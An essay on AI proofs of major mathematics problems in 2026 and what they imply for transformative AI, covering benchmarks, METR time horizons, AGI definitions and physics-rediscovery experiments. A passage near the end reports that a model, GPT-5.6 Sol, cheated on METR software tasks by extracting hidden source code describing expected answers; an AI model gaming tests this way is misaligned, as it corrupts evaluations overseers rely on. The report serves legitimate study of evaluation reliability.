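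One of OpenAI's papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis which says that all the zeros lie at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could be. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and quotes a mathematician who called its implications "staggering".

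In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, using an Anthropic model that is not public. The conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question. It implies that on most random inputs a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Ambainis, wrote on his blog that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

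The separation of VP and VNP followed on 23 November. Leslie Valiant proposed the problem in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. VP contains families of polynomials that a computer can evaluate with relatively few additions and multiplications. The result shows that VNP, a wider class, includes polynomials that are harder to evaluate, but it doesn't settle P versus NP.

### The Riemann hypothesis

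Alpöge chose this problem himself and steered Claude toward an approach that descends from work by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. That version comes down to counting the points on a curve. Suppose there are N points, and someone can build a function of degree D that has a zero of multiplicity m at every one of them. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so

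N ≤ D / m

A high multiplicity with a modest degree therefore gives a tight limit on N.

This argument fails at the first step for ordinary whole numbers, because it detects multiplicity by taking derivatives and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In his letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge says that he had Claude work on combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided it to the corresponding situation in the real problem. The simplified version led them to look at chains of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift would imitate one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over prime powers of length X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, a detail Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish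 line".

The accounts give the time the work took but not its computing cost. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov's method, so OpenAI's AI result was one of the starting points for the other company's.

*Transformation* judges that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. The main evidence for how the person and the model divided the work is a letter by Alpöge himself, who works for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge calls the cynical interpretation false.

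Claude didn't find a proof in August, when a non-mathematician was telling it to keep going. But by November OpenAI had published related work, and Anthropic may have had a better model, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results was due to Alpöge.

There is much less doubt about whether the proof is correct. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments. Rubinstein checked it at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled, Lean's kernel accepted all of them, and an independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two further checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. The files also prove the generalized hypothesis for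 Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and the readable edition has about 300,000. Six kernels accepted the compact edition.

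Most of the original length therefore came from how Claude wrote the proof, not from the difficulty of the theorem. Claude had been similarly wordy with a proof that people already understood. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days.

### Problems tried for each one solved

A list of problems that AI systems solved means little without the number they tried. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the company's August results "a selection of ten" and puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. That figure covers only the problems the model solved. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, passed on an unconfirmed rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten.

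The number of problems attempted is known for some tests. In 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models write programs and repeatedly improve them, on 67 problems. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten problems from their own research with unpublished solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, and *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that it solved five.

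| Test | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | Improved on the best known answer in 23, matched it in 36 |
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | 5 solved |
| OpenAI's August results | About 500, according to a rumor | 10 published, or 2% |
| OpenAI's October results | About 4,000 | 372 with some result, or 9%; about 234 described as fully solved, or 6% |

These rates measure different things. AlphaEvolve mostly looked for better constructions, such as tighter packings of shapes, so its successes usually improve a bound without settling the question. First Proof is the cleanest test, because outsiders chose the problems and fixed how many there would be in advance. But it had only ten problems, and people had already solved all of them.

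The October batch is the most informative about open problems. OpenAI published nothing on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, so an AI system that can solve a Millennium problem still fails at most open problems. But at the historical rate for well-known conjectures, between 0.6% and 1% a year, mathematicians would settle only 24 to 40 of 4,000 problems in a year. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's list probably included many less famous and perhaps easier problems. Even so, about 234 full solutions in one batch is far above the historical rate.

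The success rate also depends on effort. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000, so Navier–Stokes cost thousands of times as much. Some of the 3,600 or so remaining problems might be solved with that kind of spending, so the October rate shows what AI could do cheaply rather than the most it could do.

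The Riemann hypothesis should be counted alongside the other problems that people had singled out beforehand. Anyone who treats the two solved Millennium problems as a warning should also count the four that are still open. The laboratories worked on some of those four too. In October, when five problems were open, OpenAI reported advances related to the Riemann hypothesis and two others, both of which are still unsolved.

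### What general-purpose models change

Haken's program could only check arrangements of countries, and Deep Blue could only play chess. By contrast, the internal OpenAI model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof also produced the company's October papers, which covered most broad areas of mathematics. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions to a rule.

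This rules out one of the forecaster's doubts, that the method might be useless for anything but the landmark. Without that doubt, a solution raises her probability of transformative AI from 20% to 43%, rather than to 29%. But the method might still work only throughout mathematics and programming, and not on tasks without a quick and reliable check. In that case, AI could well have solved the same problems even if transformative AI weren't coming, and her estimate would rise only to about 22%. To find out whether the method is limited in this way, she needs results from other kinds of work, because she would expect hundreds more theorems either way.

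The success of general-purpose models supports Yudkowsky's argument more directly than it supports the idea that mathematics requires every human ability. His argument requires only that the methods carry over to tasks with a definite test. A model that moves easily from fluid equations to number theory already shows a little of this transfer, though moving from number theory to AI research would be a much bigger step.

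Judging a system by its method has also become harder. Outsiders could read DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, but OpenAI has not made the model behind its October results public. It released the prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of those results. Readers also can't tell from the author list how much people contributed. *Transformation* points out that OpenAI signs such papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

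### Proof and understanding

Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, published four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI. The questions address whether a theorem is true but not why it is true, and the Lean and Mathlib communities built their check around them.

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at UCLA, ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. According to Torres, he ranked a readable proof about the Euler equations as the most digested, a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes next, and the Riemann proof, which existed only as Lean code, last. Alpöge writes that he hasn't mastered large parts of the Riemann proof himself. He tried to produce a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted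 in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). One expert told *Transformation* that even Alpöge's short note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By that standard, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't change what we can infer about AI from the event. The theorem is true, people had looked for a proof for 167 years, and a system that can find one has an ability no earlier system had.

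A proof that people can read can still be wrong. The same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read it, but about eight hours later Vakil added that several had reported finding problems in it with the help of AI models.

Understanding can also come after a proof is released. Experts had worked out how the quasi-Riemann proof works within two weeks of OpenAI's October release, whereas the four-color theorem still has no explanation after fifty years. The Riemann proof may turn out more like the quasi-Riemann proof. By 22 November Rubinstein had used three AI models to write a 265-page guide to it, though the guide relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. The number theorist Jack Thorne has since given a talk on the proof to a packed lecture theatre in Cambridge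 (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

Explanation matters for the milestone because Deutsch and Kitano had both asked for it. The AI systems of 2026 were far worse at explaining their results than the mathematicians whose problems they had solved. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the paper on the six-sphere, which Alpöge had written with Claude, was "so poorly written". No program can check the clarity of an explanation the way Lean checks a proof.

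## What the same AI systems could do outside mathematics

The forecaster still needs to know whether the abilities behind the 2026 proofs extend to other kinds of work. She could start by comparing many AI models on many tests. If the models that do best at mathematics also do best on the other tests, a famous proof is some evidence of ability in other areas. Researchers have borrowed the statistical methods for this comparison from the study of human intelligence.

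### One common factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis explains such a pattern by assuming that an unobserved quantity, called a factor, affects every score. In the simplest version, with the scores on each test rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula is:

score = loading × general factor + remainder

Each model has one value of the general factor, and each test has one loading, which measures how strongly the factor affects scores on that test. The rest of a model's score on a test is peculiar to that model and test. Researchers start with only the scores and use a computer to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. For example, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring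 a loading gives the share of the variance, or spread, in that test's scores that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.8 means the factor explains 64% of it.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied this method to 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. They first removed near-duplicates, because many public models are slightly modified copies of others. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the general factor they found had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6% of the variance. In people, a general factor explains 40 to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a stronger factor, which explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten standard AI tests.

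*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting the next piece of text). Mathematics tests fell under reasoning, while summarizing news and answering questions about stories fell under comprehension, and the correlation between these two abilities was only 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so developers may improve one ability at the expense of another. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement about the number of factors partly to changes in which models researchers test.

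The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models score higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index rewards breadth, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field, so a machine like the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low.

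All of these studies use tests that can be scored, so we can't use a strong common factor among those tests to judge how well models do work that nobody knows how to score.

### Why a model can still be uneven

A correlation shows how models compare with each other, not with people. Suppose every model that was better at algebra was also better at folding laundry. The models' rankings on the two tasks would correlate perfectly, even if the best model could prove new theorems but folded laundry far worse than most people.

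Actual correlations between benchmarks are also well short of perfect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that about one model in six will have scores on the two benchmarks more than one standard deviation apart.

Even these figures depend on which models researchers include. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age, but height is almost useless for finding the fifteen-year-old with the best vocabulary. Epoch's data has the same problem because some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released years apart in the same order. The common factor is therefore good evidence that most scores rose together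 over those years, but weaker evidence about the other abilities of a particular model that has just proved a theorem.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a general component accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second, smaller component is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out long tasks with software, but worse at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was at the other end.

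Epoch offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Claude's strengths matched Anthropic's priorities, which is slight evidence for the contingent world. In that world, a famous proof might show only that a company had worked hard on mathematics. A later Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the earlier weakness in mathematics was not permanent.

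By autumn 2026, the gaps between AI performance in mathematics and in programming were fairly small. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score on Epoch's index, 166, and a record 170 on the mathematics version. It scores 164 on the software engineering version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The overall record had risen by about 16 points in the 13 months since GPT-5, so if the scales are comparable, three points equals two or three months of progress. Astra ranks lower on the broad index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which uses a different set of tests. There it only equals OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is five points behind Fable 5.1.

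### Capabilities in autumn 2026

Most of the newest results outside mathematics are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Unreleased models proved the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, and they may be more capable in other fields than the public models are.

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays an unfamiliar abstract game without being given the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By September, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard software. The adapted version keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that models can learn new tasks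 quickly, at least in a small game that signals when they have won.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success at any task length. The main figure is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, then put GPT-6 Astra's figure at about a working week and said the length was doubling every 3.6 months.

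The tasks a model can complete are much shorter if it has to be reliable. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives task lengths of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. It attributes these numbers to GPT-6, but *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so they probably belong to that older model. Extending the same curve to 99% success would give about 20 seconds, although a few faulty tasks could badly distort the curve at such high success rates.

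Researchers have more confidence in the trend in AI time horizons than in their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

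AI systems have had mixed results on office work. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. The announcement also includes a demonstration of Astra filling in a Form 1040, the main American income tax return. In 1996, Paul Saffo suggested that a test to follow chess could be completing a tax form without getting audited. The demonstration doesn't show that Astra could pass that test.

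The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, but that result is too old to describe the models of autumn 2026. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses this index and similar benchmarks to compare models with people at long practical tasks. It estimates that the best models reached the level of a "skilled generalist" around the end of August but were still below experts. It also estimates that they were above every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge, which in this analysis includes FrontierMath. The lab thinks this mostly reflects how much the models can recall.

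Its estimates for abstract puzzles are less certain. In six of ten runs of the analysis, the best models were between the average person and experts, and in the other four they were below the average person. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, so it had to make assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything.

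In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, a harder test of professional work. It covers eleven valuable fields, including law, chip design and biology, and the best model scores 12%. They built it to be difficult for the best models, so the low score doesn't mean that AI can do only 12% of the work in those fields.

### Measuring AGI by its profile

A capability profile records how well a system does on each of many kinds of task, not just its best result. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one to define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills, and a system with 100 points counts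 as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On this AGI scale, GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would therefore not raise a system's score. GPT-5's largest gap was in storing new memories, such as what a user said a week earlier, where it scored zero.

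The total depends on weighting the ten abilities equally. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, which sounds close to AGI, but it could never learn a job by doing it. The ten abilities also come from studies of people, and AI systems' abilities may not divide up the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and say that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

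GPT-5's total score is out of date for the models of autumn 2026, but the breakdown still shows where to look for gaps. Four of the 100 points are for avoiding false memories, and GPT-5 earned none of them. A wrong guess does little harm in formal mathematics, because Lean rejects it and the model can try again. A doctor or lawyer who relied on the same model might not notice the mistake.

In September 2026, after two technology executives had said that AGI was here, AGI Society, an organization of AGI researchers, assessed GPT-6 Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which a system should pass at least eight. Many of these tests had not been tried on Astra, and for Turing's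 game AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

It also points out that a more capable internal model had found the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra only helped to formalize and check it. A definition of AGI that requires breadth applies to a single system, so a profile should show which model achieved each result. Otherwise, a company with separate systems that prove theorems, drive cars and fold proteins might appear to have AGI.

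### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

The way companies train their models is a reason to expect limits on what they can do outside mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

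Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, provided making better AI counts as a checkable task. The best evidence for his argument is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

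In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra research labor almost useless, though the shortage could still matter later. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The speed-up appears on a capabilities index built from benchmarks, and progress on hard-to-score tasks could be slower.

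OpenAI's results show that AI agents' success at AI research varies widely by task. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI published a second report with the same title in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which cites that second report, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running a model after training).

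The failures at inference coding are evidence against the idea that skill carries over to any task whose results can be checked, because engineers can test whether such code is fast and correct. The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents is also well below what METR's tests would suggest. On those tests, Astra succeeds half the time at tasks of about 40 hours, more than ten times as long as the tasks given to OpenAI's agents. The comparison is rough, since the models and the standards for success may differ.

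Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a bigger gap at 80% success. His figures imply that agents succeeded that often only on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam converted those estimates from Epoch's index, so they are not METR measurements, and some real assignments may have been impossible for anyone. Still, both comparisons suggest that models do much worse on work that nobody designed as a test.

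METR tried to measure judgment directly. It asked models to design new tests of AI, but its researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap may be closing, since according to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. However, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

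Poor judgment can also be costly outside research. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop, fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one case, and plenty of new shops run by people lose money too.

Even among checkable tasks, some checks are more reliable than others. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task Sol could complete therefore depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. It is exceptionally hard to get an incorrect proof past Lean, so training on formal proofs rewards correct mathematics. Training with a weaker check may instead reward exploiting the check's flaws, and mathematics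 could then be a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve at other checkable work.

The forecaster's probability of transformative AI was 43% if the method worked across many fields, and about 22% if it worked only for mathematics and programming. Models can learn unfamiliar games and operate ordinary computer programs, so the method isn't limited to those two fields. But the models are unreliable at practical work, so her estimate should be between the two figures.

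### Economic effects so far

An AI counts as transformative because of its effect on the world, so forecasters can also look for that effect in economic data. GDP can mislead them because it includes spending on AI as well as the results of using it, and only the results could amount to a change like the industrial revolution. For example, constructing data centers would add to that year's GDP even if companies never switched them on.

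The evidence on jobs is mixed. Huxiu reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. It also cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff.

The effects should appear early in programming, since models are so good at it. But faster coding doesn't necessarily mean much more software, because coding is only part of developing it.

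A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For example, if coding became 2.8 times as fast but software releases rose by only 30%, then f, the share of the work that is coding, would be about 36%. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%, until AI could also speed up the other work.

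The formula also applies to Yudkowsky's argument that AI will speed up AI research. To double the pace of research, AI would have to speed up at least half of the work. For a speed-up of 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, just under a quarter would be enough. For a speed-up of three times, the top of the range, AI would have to speed up at least two thirds of the work, including much that is difficult to check.

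## Experiments on whether AI can rediscover known physics

In a rediscovery test, researchers give an AI only the knowledge available before a known discovery and ask it to make that discovery. They already know what a right answer looks like, so they don't have to judge a new theory.

To test whether AI can rediscover a known result in physics, researchers train a model only on texts from before a cutoff date shortly before the discovery. They then describe facts that the physics of the time couldn't explain, ask the model to explain them, and compare its answer with the historical one. Hassabis's version, with a cutoff of 1911 and general relativity as the answer, is the best known, but researchers have run simpler versions since the 1970s.

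### BACON and Kepler's third law

The first well-known attempts used numerical data instead of texts. Pat Langley began writing a series of programs called BACON in the late 1970s and developed them with Herbert Simon and others. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that the third version recovered forms of Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and the ideal gas law, among others.

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe the three rules that BACON applied to a pair of quantities:

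- If one rises as the other rises, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.
- If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has this value.

BACON treated each new quantity just like the original ones, so it could apply the rules again and build up complicated formulas.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. The table gives D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years. The figures come from Wolfram (2019), in *Rediscovering Kepler’s Third Law*, except for Jupiter's distance, which comes from Tycho Brahe's observations, as given by Heeffer in *Models of Scientific Discovery*.

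| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.863 | 0.439 | 2.281 | 1.000 |

D rises with P, so BACON calculates D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. BACON then applies the third rule and proposes Kepler's law.

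Heeffer, a historian of science, doubts that this counts as a discovery. The first version of BACON didn't even use real planets. Its authors made up three, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that another formula fits these three equally well:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

He concludes that the programmers had set up BACON's rules to find Kepler's law. This conclusion is too strong, because the same three rules also found Galileo's law of falling bodies. Real data would also have ruled out his formula, which gives Mercury an orbital period of about minus nine days.

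His more serious criticism is that people had already chosen the variables. BACON was given the planets' distances and periods, the two quantities that the law relates. Kepler wrote that he had worked on Brahe's observations for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618. Those observations recorded where the planets appeared in the sky, so somebody first had to decide that the planets go around the Sun, work out their distances, and suspect that distance and period were connected. Kepler suspected it because he believed that God had arranged the planets according to geometry and musical harmony.

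In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, researchers gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without telling them what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. Since more than a quarter of the participants found the formula once they had the right numbers, finding it was probably not what took Kepler seventeen years.

### Newton's law from orbits

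In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used much richer data. It gave the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour for 30 years. They trained a neural network to predict each body's acceleration. The network calculated a force between every pair of bodies, added up the forces on each one, and divided the total by an adjustable number that played the role of the body's mass.

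A second program then looked for a short formula that would reproduce the forces the network had learned. It tested more than a hundred million, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. This formula predicted later orbits better than the network had. When Lemos and colleagues re-estimated the masses with it, the average error fell from about 9% to 1.6%.

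The program worked out the masses, which were not in the data, but Lemos and colleagues had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every direction. They acknowledge that the method needed this help. The position data also came from a NASA system that calculates orbits by fitting a model of gravity to observations, so they already followed a known law closely.

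*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes another network that went further toward choosing its own variables. The network was trained on the paths of an object moving under gravity. It needed only two quantities to describe the motion, both mixtures of the object's distance and velocity. This partly answers the criticism of BACON, although people still chose which motion to train the network on.

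Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues had less success. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes their experiment in its summary of a report by Philip Ball in *Nature*. The researchers gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about orbits, but it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of a single law for all of them. The success of Lemos and colleagues may therefore have depended largely on the assumptions they built in.

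### Language models trained on old texts

A language model can in principle read everything that physicists of a period had read, so nobody has to select the relevant columns of data for it. But researchers have to train a new model from scratch. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1900 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

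Michael Hla, an independent researcher, did this with GPT-1900, also known as Machina Mirabilis, which has 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). He trained it on 22 billion tokens (fragments of words) from texts dated before 1900, and then on physics texts and conversations. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he also used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that contradict 19th-century physics.

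Hla hoped that the model would arrive at quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. He described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator whose passenger can't tell gravity from acceleration. The model's best answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. 张 reports that the model usually failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics books without working out how the facts were connected. The version on the model card scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, but he had trained it on questions much like those in the test.

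*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. The team trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. General relativity was already 15 years old by then, so Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether it can arrive at later ideas instead, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they report results only from other tests.

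In one of these, they gave Talkie example programs in Python, a modern programming language, asked it to write new ones, and ran those to see whether they worked. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. The most interesting was a decoder for a simple cipher, which Talkie produced from the encoder by changing a plus to a minus. This suggests that the model could apply the idea of an inverse to something absent from its training texts, though doing so is much simpler than devising a new physical theory.

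Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM and compared it with the other two models. They tested all three on historical events from before each model's cutoff and on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

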